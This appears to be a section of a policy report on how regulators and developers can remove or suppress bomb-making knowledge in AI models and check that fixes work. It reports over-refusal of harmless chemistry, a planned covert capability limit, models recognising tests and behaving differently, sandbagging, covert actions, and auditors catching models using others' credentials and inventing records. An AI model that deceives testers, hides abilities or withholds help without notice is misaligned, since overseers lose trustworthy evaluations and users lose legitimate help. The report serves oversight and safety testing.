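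Filters can also disrupt work in fields far from the danger. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that older models had to help with 74% of the tasks on the SRE Bench benchmark, and that the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures.

Users could see these switches, but Anthropic had first planned to make Fable 5 give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports an estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics were furious, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible one within about two days of the launch.

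Hidden suppression would be particularly bad for regulatory testing, because a tester who gets a poor answer about explosives could not tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. An attacker might learn less from a hidden limit than from a refusal, but a developer could keep this advantage by disclosing the limit only to the regulator.

### Excessive refusal in chemistry

Wang and colleagues tested models on 50 harmless molecules and 32 explosives, which allows a direct comparison between the two groups. The figures below are for each model's highest reasoning setting. The last column counts responses that revealed some relevant chemistry before ending in a refusal.

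| Model | Refused, harmless molecules | Refused, explosives | Partly answered before refusing, explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| Fable 5 | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 97% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 80% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 80% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | 40% | 9% |

The refusal rates exclude partial answers, which makes some models look safer than they were. About a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses on explosives disclosed some information before refusing. The model cleanly refused 80% of the rest, or a little over half of the total. Nobody checked whether the chemistry in these answers was correct, so they show that the safeguards failed but don't prove uplift.

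Fable 5 refused every request about explosives, but it also refused almost two in five requests about harmless molecules. It refused 75 of 800 routine questions about the properties of molecules, such as how many rings one contains. The researchers work for onepot AI, which uses language models for chemistry and so benefits from fewer refusals. However, the harmless molecules come from a public database, and others can repeat the test. The figures predate the August change to Fable 5's biology filter.

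Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of error in one score, √(c × r), where c is the share of harmless requests that a model answers and r is its average refusal rate for controlled substances. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. GPT-5.5 scored about 85%, Fable 5 about 84%, and Muse Spark 23%. A regulator could use a similar score to compare repairs, but it should also publish c and r, because the formula weights them equally and few people would consider refusing to help a student as serious as helping a bomber.

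Better knowledge of molecules might not be enough to prevent excessive refusal. *SafeMol* (2026) describes safety training for a specialised chemistry model, which afterwards also refused to give experimental procedures for some harmless molecules. These refusals depended little on how closely the molecule resembled the hazardous ones in the training data. The model may have learned to associate danger with requests for a procedure, a kind of request working chemists make all the time.

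### Choosing a method under a deadline

A developer with a deadline to stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions can suppress them in several ways. The times for the threshold and for refusal training are rough estimates, and the other times come from Fable 5.

| Change | Time needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower an existing classifier's threshold | Hours or days | Raise it again |
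| Train a classifier to block a new technique | About two weeks | Switch back to the old classifier |
| Rewrite a broad classifier to allow more harmless requests | Several weeks | Switch back to the old classifier |
| Train the model to refuse | Days or weeks, plus retesting the whole model | Restore the old weights and lose any later improvements |

Lowering the classifier's threshold is the fastest fix, but it blocks more harmless requests and works only if the classifier already covers explosives. Refusal training takes longer to release safely because it changes weights the model uses for everything else, which could make answers worse on unrelated subjects. Its advantage is that it is part of the model, so it offers some protection when a developer publishes the weights, although users can train it away. The best plan for most closed models is to block the answers with a classifier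 now and add the failures to the next round of refusal training.

Smaller companies may need more time than this, because Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. A repair may also reach some customers later than others. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the new biology classifier went live on the company's own services on August 6 and was due to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. An order should therefore specify which services its deadline covers.

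A deadline also encourages a developer to block broadly, since a regulator can punish a dangerous answer much more easily than an unnecessary refusal. Broad blocking is acceptable for a few weeks. Anthropic had commercial reasons to narrow its biology filter, because many customers ask about health. Quarry engineers are a far smaller market and could wait much longer for a narrower filter, so an order about explosives should include a second deadline for reducing false positives.

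## Removing knowledge: data filtering and unlearning

Removal, unlike suppression, is meant to leave a model without the dangerous knowledge. As *Deep Ignorance* explains, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses. Developers can try to remove knowledge by data filtering or unlearning.

### Four claims about a repaired model

A developer who announces that a model "no longer knows" how to make a bomb could be making any of four claims.

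| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't give the instructions | Its answers to ordinary requests in many wordings |
| Nobody can prompt it into giving them | Long, adaptive attacks by skilled testers, with any outside filters switched off |
| Nobody can cheaply retrain it to give them | Further training on relevant text, with a record of how much it took |
| It never learned them | Records of the training data, and signs that the model picks up the subject as slowly as a beginner |

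Resistance to retraining matters when outsiders can change a model's weights, for instance because the developer published them or lets customers fine-tune the model.

"Cheaply" needs a number. A sensible yardstick is a model that never saw the material:

R = T(repaired) / T(untaught)

Here T is the amount of text a model has to train on before it performs as well on the subject as an ordinary model. An R close to 1 means the repaired model has about as little knowledge of the subject as a model never trained on it, while an R close to 0 means most of the knowledge remains.

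A model that never learned bomb-making instructions might still produce them, because it can work some things out from related knowledge. A developer who has proved that the training data contained no bomb-making manual therefore still has to test the model's answers.

### How RMU scrambles a model's signals

The standard unlearning method in recent comparisons is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. RMU trains the model further on two collections, "forget" text about the dangerous subject and harmless "retain" text. *LLM Unlearning* gives the error that this training reduces:

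L = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

In this formula, x_F is a piece of forget text and x_R is a piece of retain text. The activations at one chosen layer are h in the model under repair and h₀ in an untouched copy. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that the developer picks once before training. The number c sets how far to push in that direction, and α sets the weight given to preserving harmless knowledge.

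The first term is small when dangerous text produces the meaningless signal c·u, whatever the text was about, and the second is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before. Later layers then receive no useful information when the subject is dangerous. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in its next word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

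The formula doesn't reward erasing facts, so training can reduce the error by disrupting the signal at one layer while leaving the facts elsewhere in the weights. The retraining experiments below support the conclusion of *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the method and a test for it. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to write. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous part, such as an earlier step or a single component, so that publishing the test wouldn't teach anyone to build a weapon. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

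The first version of the method was called CUT. It pushed activations in the direction of a novice, which the researchers found by subtracting the model's activations for "You are an expert at" a subject from those for "You are a novice at" it. RMU replaced this with the random direction. The results for CUT were:

| Model | Biology questions | Hacking questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
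| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The method was a large advance in 2024. On Zephyr-7B, it removed more of the dangerous knowledge than three rival methods and did less damage to general knowledge. An automated attack on Yi-34B, tested with two prompts, got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500. Two prompts are far too few to show that nobody can prompt the model into answering.

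The near-random scores are also weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest option would get 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that knew no biology but was good at taking tests could easily outscore both altered models. The method probably disrupted how these models process such questions, including their ability to guess well.

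CUT also removed knowledge the researchers had wanted to keep, and scores fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts to protect this knowledge, but the method worked better with general encyclopedia articles, because text close to the dangerous subject tended to restore what had been removed. A developer removing a model's knowledge of explosives would face the same problem with mining manuals. Including them might restore some of the dangerous knowledge, but leaving them out might make the model useless to a quarry engineer.

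Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. Their description of chemical threats includes making explosives, so the test that made unlearning popular gives no evidence that it works on bomb-making knowledge.

### Unlearning since 2024

*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning can also make a model misbehave on a harmless question if the question contains a single word from the forget text. An engineer who asks why an explosive failed to go off, and names it, might get nonsense in reply, which could be worse than a refusal if it sounded like advice.

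*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the loss of harmless knowledge to the way RMU-type methods push all of a layer's activations indiscriminately, although harmful and harmless knowledge overlap there. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmless and hazardous requests share much of their vocabulary, including chemical reaction equations, so a model's early layers represent them similarly. The two mostly separate in the deeper layers. Methods that protect general knowledge, such as trivia, can therefore still damage harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous material.

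The best methods work quite well against prompts. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations for dangerous text at right angles to their original direction. It did about as well overall as filtering the training data against ordinary questions and prompt-based attacks, but retraining quickly removed its protection.

### Relearning

Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with modest further training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) measured how much training this took, using small models and ordinary biology from Wikipedia. A model altered with RMU matched an unmodified model after about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text. A model originally trained without biology and related subjects needed 92 million. By the measure above, R is 13/92, or about 0.14, so the unlearned model was much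 closer to the unmodified model than to one never trained on biology.

The gap between filtering and unlearning seems to widen as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared RMU with filtering on medical knowledge in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Its largest RMU model needed one-thirteenth as much retraining text as a model trained on data with medical words and phrases filtered out. Leading models are far larger, so unlearning may protect them even less.

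*Deep Ignorance* found that further training on harmless text unrelated to biology was enough to undo circuit breaking. A company that customised an unlearned model with its own documents might therefore restore dangerous knowledge without knowing it. One explanation, which the paper quotes from Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

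Some recent methods try to block the relearning itself. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes one that works in three steps:

1. Train a disposable copy of the model on the dangerous text and see which internal units become more active.
2. Find those units in the real model.
3. Push their inputs far below zero, where small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the output.

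Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change would help, so it makes little progress through units in that state. This is a sensible target because it addresses retraining directly. But anyone with the weights can train them differently, so testers who know how the defence works should attack it before anyone relies on it.

Unlearning is still worth using as an extra safeguard on a closed model, where users can't alter the weights. On the evidence so far, a developer shouldn't use it to support a claim that the knowledge is gone.

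### Leaving it out of the training data

Data filtering has produced much stronger results against retraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about weapons-related biology.

The filter started with a list of terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. The researchers tried two ways of handling the rest. A strict filter removed all of them, and a looser one used a classifier in the last part of training to keep those that looked harmless.

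The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. Their retraining runs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and an attacker who can do that can probably train for longer. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since even their harmless substitute was expensive to produce. This argument is reasonable when applied to biological weapons but weaker for explosives, because manuals have circulated for decades and an attacker would have less to collect.

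Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous text that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text.

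Even if a developer filtered every explosives manual out of the training data, a model that knows ordinary chemistry might still be able to help an attacker who has one. The attacker could paste in an old manual and ask why the device had failed. By contrast, a model that only repeats a passage the attacker already has may be of little help.

The same property could help legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use material in a separate database and let only trusted customers' models search it. A verified quarry company could then get precise answers about explosives from a model that itself contained little information about them.

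The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text, hoping to confuse the model further. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the model's scores, perhaps because the model still learned from the false documents how people write about the subject.

### How precise a filter can be

Anthropic's own study got a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a new model on the rest. Its score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing alone scores 25%:

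(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The drop after filtering is too large to be chance, but the unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment is weak evidence about capable models. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge at the filter setting they chose. When they filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

They also found that a classifier's test score doesn't reliably show how well it filters. The classifier that scored highest, a large model following written rules, was tested on documents that another model had invented. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge. A regulator should therefore ask for the finished model's results as well as the filter's accuracy.

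False positives are a problem here too. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* project caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. An explosives filter with the same precision would discard more harmless documents than dangerous ones, and many of the harmless ones would probably be about mining, chemistry or war.

Removing words and phrases instead of whole documents wastes less data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this on medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Removing words and phrases made the model slightly worse at biology, but not noticeably worse at subjects further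 from medicine.

The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could tell unfamiliar material from familiar. This addresses the common worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse it. But the filtered models were bad at telling one branch of medicine from another. By analogy, a model without explosives knowledge might learn to refuse everything about explosives, including the engineer's question.

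### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on labels, and nobody can label billions of documents perfectly. Some researchers therefore train the model on the dangerous text but direct what it learns from that text into a small part of the network, which they then delete.

Shilov and colleagues set aside a few units in each layer for biology. Training on documents labelled as biology could change only those units. For documents labelled as harmless, the researchers switched those units off, so the rest of the network had to work without them. After training, they set those units' weights to zero.

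Surprisingly, once the reserved units had begun to specialise, much of what the model learned from unlabelled biology text was also stored in them. The finished model needed 92 million tokens of retraining to regain the removed biology knowledge, as many as a model trained with the strict filter, and it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Training took about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. These models had at most 254 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

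Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) extended this idea by adding a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off removed most of what the model knew about that subject, closely matching the effect of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, switching off modules removed much more knowledge than filtering did.

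Modules would suit a regulator because one training run can serve different users. The public could get a model without the explosives module, and verified engineers could get the full one. Producing five versions by filtering would require training five models. A developer could also delete the module before publishing the weights.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied a related technique to models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Nobody has yet published a test on a leading model. Roland and colleagues expect that developers may not want the extra complexity. They also warn that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate from a useful one if the two overlap too much.

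### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest public trial of knowledge removal so far concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it planned to publish the weights by November 4. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from two later stages of training, the text for "mid-training" and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming in both.

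Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version scored 90.5% and the released model 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

Removal doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still outperformed its predecessor, so the public got better hacking help than before, though less than Moonshot could have offered. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, a much more modest goal than removing the model's hacking ability.

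The predecessor, Kimi K3, posed little threat compared with the best closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American government tests in which Kimi K3 was much worse than those models at attacking software, although its safeguards did nothing to stop the attempts.

The effect may be small partly because Moonshot acted late in training, after the model had been trained on a great deal of data. I would guess that programming itself is the larger reason, but nobody has separated the two.

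The knowledge that lets a model repair code often also lets it find ways to break that code, and Moonshot had good reasons to keep that knowledge in the model.

### From biology and hacking to explosives

None of these experiments measured knowledge of explosives. Whether their results apply to it depends on how much of the subject a model has to memorise rather than work out.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. An exact explosive formulation is a precise fact, and a filter might well keep it out. But the reasons some compounds are unstable are widely taught in chemistry courses, and removing them would make the model worse at teaching students and warning people about accidents.

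A calculation shows why the model's strength matters. If a filtered model can work out each step of a ten-step procedure correctly with probability r, and the steps are independent, it gets the whole procedure right with probability r¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Filtering could therefore ruin a weak model's instructions but barely affect a strong model's. In practice, the steps aren't independent, and an attacker can correct mistakes or supply a missing step. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the related possibility that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

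OpenAI's open-weight models offer a little practical evidence about filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered the models' training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". NBC News jailbroke these models almost every time, though the biological answers that an expert reviewed would probably not have worked as a whole. Filtering might explain why the answers fell short, but a mediocre model trained without filtering might have produced similar ones.

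Filtering bomb-making manuals out of the training data still seems worthwhile, because it costs little and removes the easiest source of exact instructions. A regulator should expect filtering to make a leading model's answers about bomb-making less reliable, but should not assume that it prevents them.

### Why filtering suits the next model

Filtering the training data is quick. For *Deep Ignorance*, it took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. The delay comes from having to repeat pre-training afterwards, and the public keeps using the old model until the new one is ready.

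A developer that saved a copy of the model before the later stages of training could repeat only those stages with cleaner data, which would be much faster than starting again. Moonshot's changes were of this kind. But repeating the later stages can't remove anything the model learned earlier, which for explosives probably includes most of the chemistry.

An order about bomb-making instructions should therefore require classifiers and access limits as the urgent fix, and data filtering for the next model. The regulator would need to see the filter's rules and a sample of what it removed, which companies rarely volunteer. Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune that the large developers could afford such filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

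Timing matters even more for removable modules, because a regulator that wants a topic covered has to say so before training begins. A developer that gave explosives their own module could switch it off within minutes of an order, but one that had made modules only for virology and hacking would have no explosives module to switch off.

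## How to tell whether a fix has worked

A fix to a chatbot has worked if the failure that testers reported and related failures are gone, no new ones have appeared, and the chatbot is still useful. Suppose again that testers have 200 prompts that get a chatbot to give bomb-making instructions.

| What has to be true | How to check it | What a bad repair looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The reported failure is gone | Send the 200 prompts again, many times each | The model refuses 39 times and answers on the 40th |
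| Related failures are gone | Reword and translate the prompts, ask about other devices, spread the questions over a long conversation | The model refuses in English and answers in French |
| No new failures have appeared | Rerun older tests on other dangers, such as poisons and hacking | The retrained model is now easier to jailbreak on poisons |
| Useful abilities remain | Ask the questions of quarry engineers and chemistry students, and set ordinary tasks | The engineer gets a refusal |

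Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier is evidence only that the reported failure was mostly gone.

If a prompt produced a dangerous output 1% of the time before the repair, an unrepaired model would still have a 37% chance of refusing it 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 5% chance of refusing it 300 times in a row. Testers should therefore record how often each prompt worked before the repair, so that they know how many times to repeat it afterwards.

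Useful abilities can be hard to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, estimated the length of coding task that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number reliable. Comparing results from before and after a fix is useful only if testers apply the same scoring rule both times.

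### Regression tests and hidden questions

Programmers who fix a bug usually keep a test for it, called a regression test, and rerun it after every later change to see whether the bug has come back. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends the same practice for language models inside products such as clinical research software. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often turns a newly discovered kind of failure into a fixed set of tasks and tracks the results from one model to the next. The 200 bomb-making prompts would make a good regression test.

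Prompts that the developer has already seen are a poor test of a fix. But the developer needs some of the prompts that produced dangerous outputs to find out what went wrong, so if there are 200, the regulator could disclose 100 and withhold the rest. If the repaired model then answers none of the disclosed prompts but 40 of the withheld ones, the developer has mostly taught it to refuse the disclosed prompts.

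The regulator should divide the prompts by technique rather than at random. If ten prompts are rewordings of one trick and five land in each half, the five hidden prompts will closely resemble the five disclosed ones.

Hidden questions also become less reliable with reuse. When a tester sends them to a closed model, they reach the developer's servers, where the developer can read them unless it has agreed not to. Even a pass or fail result reveals some information that the developer can use if it is allowed to try again. Suppose an ineffective repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer that submits 14 such repairs, each with an independent chance, has about an even chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Testers should therefore use new questions for each resubmission.

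A developer can train to the test without intending to cheat. Its engineers may try several versions of a fix and keep the one with the best score, which partly reflects luck on those questions. But learning from a test can also help. OpenAI once paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, wrote adversarial tests based on the failures it had seen, and found that improving on those tests made the model safer in real use. The improvement probably carried over because the tests resembled the model's actual work. One-line questions about bombs are much less like what a patient attacker would try, so improvement on them is probably less likely to carry over.

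### What a clean result proves

Suppose the repaired model gets n test requests and fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials with no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A model that fails at that rate would give about 3,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests. The bound is the highest rate that reasonably fits the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.47%.

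A tester needs three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. A program can send that many requests, but at that scale grading errors would far outnumber any real failures.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the requests the model will get, and that each trial adds new information. Sending 50 prompts 20 times each gives 1,000 trials, but you can learn little from them about how the model will respond to a 51st prompt. For predicting responses to new prompts, the sample size is closer to 50, and the bound is about 6%.

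These assumptions don't hold for an attacker. Random testing estimates the average chance that a request gets dangerous help from the model, whereas an attacker looks for the request with the highest chance. If one request in a million always works and the rest never do, the average failure rate is one in a million, but an attacker who finds that request succeeds every time. The attempts also aren't independent, because the attacker learns from each refusal.

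Testers can still use statistics if they count attackers instead of requests. Suppose 20 expert teams, chosen at random from a larger pool, each spend a week attacking the repaired model and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, at most about 14% of such teams would succeed in a week (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). That limit is much higher than 0.3%, but it is a much better guide to whether a determined person could get bomb-making instructions, although it doesn't cover a team that has a year.

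### What an overall score can hide

A test of 1,000 questions spread evenly over 31 risks would have about 32 questions per risk. A model that failed every question on one risk and passed all the others would score about 96.8%, well above a pass mark of, say, 90%.

A model could pass China's national standard, which has a 90% pass mark, while failing every question on some risks. The standard's minimums for each risk govern only the number of questions in the bank. Terrorism, for example, needs only 50 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted bank, or 2.5%. A model that failed every question on three such risks and got the rest right could expect to score 92.5%.

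The standard's separate refusal test is stricter, with a 95% pass mark and 17 risks, but a model can also pass it while failing completely on one risk. The question bank may have as few as 500 questions, with as few as 20 on a single risk. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those 20, and the model is allowed 15 mistakes. A model that answered every question on that risk and refused all the others would therefore pass about 95% of the time. If the developer spread the 500 questions evenly over the 17 risks, the same model would probably fail.

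A regulator could fix this by setting a pass mark for each risk, but the test would need many more questions. With 32 questions on explosives and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 9%. Getting that bound down to 0.3% for all 31 risks would take 31,000 questions. It makes more sense to use most of the questions on the few risks that could kill people and accept rougher estimates for the rest.

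### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study in which nine models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models recognized many tests by their artificial web pages and telltale formatting. They also labeled too many transcripts as tests, so part of their apparent awareness is a general tendency to guess "test".

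Later models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found awareness of the test in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. These percentages don't show a trend, because they come from different tests and a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't. But OpenAI says that models get better at spotting artificial details as they become more capable.

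#### Which way the results move

A fix may appear to work because the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and o4-mini to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement therefore probably occurred because the models suspected a test, but the headline figures don't show how much.

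By contrast, OpenAI's newer study found that all six models it compared respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real situations. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen drew the real situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

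The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

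A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A regulator can't correct for this evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin, because it can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in real use. For explosives, tests seem more likely to overstate safety. A blunt request for a bomb is easy to recognize as a test, while a real attacker has good reason to pose as someone who uses explosives legitimately, such as a quarry engineer.

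A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned a model could hide dangerous abilities during an assessment, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice. This matters most for repairs meant to remove knowledge, because a model that no longer knows how to make a bomb and one that is holding back give equally bad answers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects something like this in the latest OpenAI model, whose scores fell slightly on some biological tests while one outside evaluator found large improvements. That is a guess, and ordinary differences between the tests could also explain the mismatch.

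#### AISI's warning

Testers find out whether a model suspects a test mainly by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) warned that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Monitoring typically means that one model reviews another's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If that reasoning becomes less informative, a model could recognise a test without leaving any sign of it. A low measured rate of awareness would then be poor evidence that the test had fooled the model.

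### How testers respond

One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. If the task involves tools, another model simulates their output. Transformer reports that OpenAI used this method to test GPT-5.6 Sol on its employees' coding tasks, and found that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. OpenAI admits that a mistake in the simulated output can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

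Replaying conversations is a good way to check that a fix hasn't made a model less useful, because the sample is full of ordinary requests, but it can't reliably show whether the model still gives bomb-making instructions. If only one conversation in 100,000 includes a real attempt to get them, a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain about one such attempt.

To find rare failures, OpenAI uses auditor agents. These are models with a large computing budget, and they change the task, watch the tested model's response and adapt the next attempt. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an auditor exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a new fixed test from it.

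It is hard to hide a tester's identity from a model. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it. Testers also have to hide from the developer, which could recognise a regulator's account and give it stricter filters. Ofcom's use of its own accounts and devices to check Grok is a sensible precaution.

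A regulator can trust a retest of a new filter more than a retest of refusal training, provided that the test requests resemble real ones. If the filter is a separate classifier that reads only the conversation, it gives the same text the same score in a test and in use, so evaluation awareness is much less of a problem.

### Who should retest, and how soon

The developer should retest first, because it can start within hours and has the records needed to find the cause. But it also has the strongest interest in passing. Government testers don't share that interest and can keep questions secret, but there are few of them. Outside firms can supply more people, though a firm that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to test leniently.

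A tester's level of access matters as well as its independence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access that can include saved versions of its models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. With this access, a tester could check whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions, which can't be established just by chatting with the model. But OpenAI chose the firms, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. When a regulator orders a fix, it should choose the tester and hold the hidden test questions itself, even if the developer pays for the testing.

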